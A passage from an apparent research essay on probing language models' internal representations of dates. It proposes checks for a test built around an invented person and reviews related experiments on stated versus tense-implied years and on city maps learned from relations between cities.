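- Real people in similar sentences show whether the probe still works there. If it doesn't, its failure on Kimberly Voss is uninformative.
- The model should be able to state her year of death when asked. Even then, it may work out the year only after the question, in which case the activation at her name won't contain it.
- Different events should lead to the same date. "One year after Columbus first crossed the Atlantic" also gives 1493. Without this check, a probe that detected only "long after" or "long before" could pass.

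A model that worked out the digits of 1493 would also pass this test, so researchers would still need to check whether its wrong answers are close to 1493 or have individual digits wrong.

### The closest experiments

Researchers don't seem to have run these tests on dates, either with misleading names or with invented people. In the closest experiment, Van Adrichem and colleagues measured a model's estimate of the current year in two ways. They asked the model, and they found the first year for which it was more likely to continue "In [year] there" with "is", "are" or "will" than with "was" or "were".

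They then told a version of OLMo2-1B, trained to use such messages, that the current year was some year between 1900 and 2250. Across 351 target years, the model stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tense changed at the right year only 1.7% of the time. The year implied by its tense always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so near misses don't explain the low figure. Of the other models they tested, Qwen3.5-4B stated every target year correctly, but its tense matched only 0.6% of them. Qwen3.5-27B had the best result for tense, at 53.3%.

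Editing the weights that link years to tenses had the opposite effect. For all eight targets, it brought the year implied by the tense to within six years of each target, while the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. So a description can change the date a model states without changing how the model treats dates elsewhere. A test with invented people should therefore include an indirect sign of the date, such as whether Kimberly Voss has a telephone in the model's output.

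Experiments with places have removed the name as a clue. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on distances between known cities and an unknown place with a label such as "City 50337". The label has no useful associations before fine-tuning, so the models had to infer the location from the distances. The paper then asked them which city and country the place was in and what people ate there. It concludes that language models can infer such hidden facts from scattered training data and put them into words. The experiment tested the models' answers, not their activations. A version for dates could fine-tune a model on the age differences between known people and a person identified only by a number, then ask which wars that person lived through.

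Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers from scratch on geometry questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them, and probed their activations. The training data identified the cities only by ID number and never included their coordinates. A linear probe could still recover latitude and longitude after training on most of the seven types of question. This map could only have come from relations between cities, so associations can produce an encoding of position. However, Park's answers were calculated from the coordinates, and Park notes that one might expect a map to form under those conditions. Text about people records dates much less directly.

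Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned a model that had learned all seven types of question. After fine-tuning on angles and compass directions, a probe trained on 4,000 other cities located the new ones fairly well. After fine-tuning on distances and perimeters, the probe failed completely. Across all pairs of question types, errors were nearly ten times larger for pairs that included distance. But a model fine-tuned only on distances could still answer distance questions about the new cities. A model can presumably have usable information about a new item in a form that a probe trained on familiar items misses. If a probe trained on real people failed on Kimberly Voss, the model might still encode her date.
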